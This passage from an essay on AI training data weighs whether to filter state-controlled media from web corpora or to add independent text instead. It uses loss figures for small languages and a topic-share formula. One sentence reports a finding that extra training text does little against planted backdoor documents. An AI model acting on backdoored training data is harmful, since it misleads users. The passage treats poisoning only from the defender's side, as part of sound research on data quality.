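Critics can reasonably object that filtering may become political selection. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" partly because politicians use it to discredit media they oppose. A government could also press developers to delete a rival's news and keep its own.

State Media Monitor reclassified Voice of America as controlled media in 2025, so a developer who deleted all controlled media would have kept its articles in 2024 and removed them a year later, including old ones that had not changed. The 2025 list also classifies Al Jazeera as controlled, along with every English-language state media page that Li and colleagues found from Singapore and South Africa. Few developers would want to treat all of these like RT, but if they make exceptions, they are relying on their own political judgement.

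But developers already select text when they use quality scores and lists of blocked sites. Even a collection with no political filter reflects the choices of censors and of publishers who block crawlers. The objection is a better argument for openness than for doing nothing. If a developer publishes its list of blocked sites and its reasons, as Tilde did in outline, outsiders can dispute individual decisions.

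Another objection is that many governments fund good public broadcasters, so a filter based on funding alone would delete the BBC. A developer could instead use State Media Monitor's seven ratings and remove only the most tightly controlled outlets. Even then, the rating applies to a whole company, so the filter would treat a state agency's football results the same way as its reports on a war.

Small languages could lose the most from filtering. The table shows how much of FineWeb-2 two possible filters would remove, calculated from Li and colleagues' figures.

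| Language | Pages lost by removing controlled outlets | Pages lost by removing all state media |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10.4% | 17.8% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Khmer | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Turkmen | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Russian | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Māori | 0% | 6.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 0% | 6.4% |

Removing all state media would damage the Māori and Scottish Gaelic data for no obvious benefit, since the state media found in those languages are independent broadcasters. Removing only state-controlled outlets would avoid this but would still delete a tenth of the Uyghur pages. That loss may be more harmful than its size suggests, because news articles are usually written by competent speakers, while much of the other web text in small languages is poor. The deleted Uyghur pages might also include Radio Free Asia's reports on Chinese repression.

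### Adding independent text instead

Developers who delete state media from their training data still lack the independent articles that publishers have withheld from crawlers. They could instead pay for those articles, or give more weight to the independent text they already have. The NSA and its partners also suggest adding enough harmless data to outnumber the bad, provided there is little bad data to begin with.

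The better choice depends on how much state text a filter can find. Suppose a subject has s state pages and n independent ones. A filter that removes a fraction r of the state pages leaves a topic share of (1 − r)s / [(1 − r)s + n]. Adding a independent pages gives s / (s + n + a). The two results are equal when

a = nr / (1 − r).

The number of state pages cancels out. For the disputed river, with 6,000 state pages and 2,000 independent ones, the formula gives the following figures.

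| Share of state pages the filter finds | State's topic share afterwards | Independent pages that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0 |
| 12% | 73% | 273 |
| 50% | 60% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 23% | 18,000 |

A list of domains would have found only 12% of the state text in CulturaX's Chinese pages, and a developer could achieve the same result as removing that text by adding 273 independent articles. If good matching finds 90%, removal is much easier than commissioning or licensing the 18,000 independent articles needed for the same result. A filter can't find secretly sponsored articles that nobody can identify, so only adding text has any effect against them.

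Repeating existing pages is cheaper than buying new ones. Tilde's developers repeated text in their smaller languages up to 2.5 times, staying below the level at which they expected memorisation to increase. Repeating the 2,000 independent river pages 2.5 times would in effect add 3,000 pages and reduce the state's share to about 55%. It would add no new facts or arguments, though, and the developer would still have to decide which pages were independent. Misjudging a page would do less damage than it would with a filter, because the page would stay in the collection.

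Souly and colleagues found that extra training text offers little protection against a backdoor, so a developer has to find and remove the planted documents. More independent writing should help with ordinary political questions, where different accounts compete. This prediction comes from the idea of topic share, and nobody has yet tested it in a large model.

Independent text may also be scarce in the languages that need it most. New independent reporting in Turkmen, for example, would have to come from exiles, translators or foreign broadcasters. One of the main foreign sources is the Turkmen service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the U.S. government now funds openly. A filter based on the 2025 labels would delete it as controlled state media.
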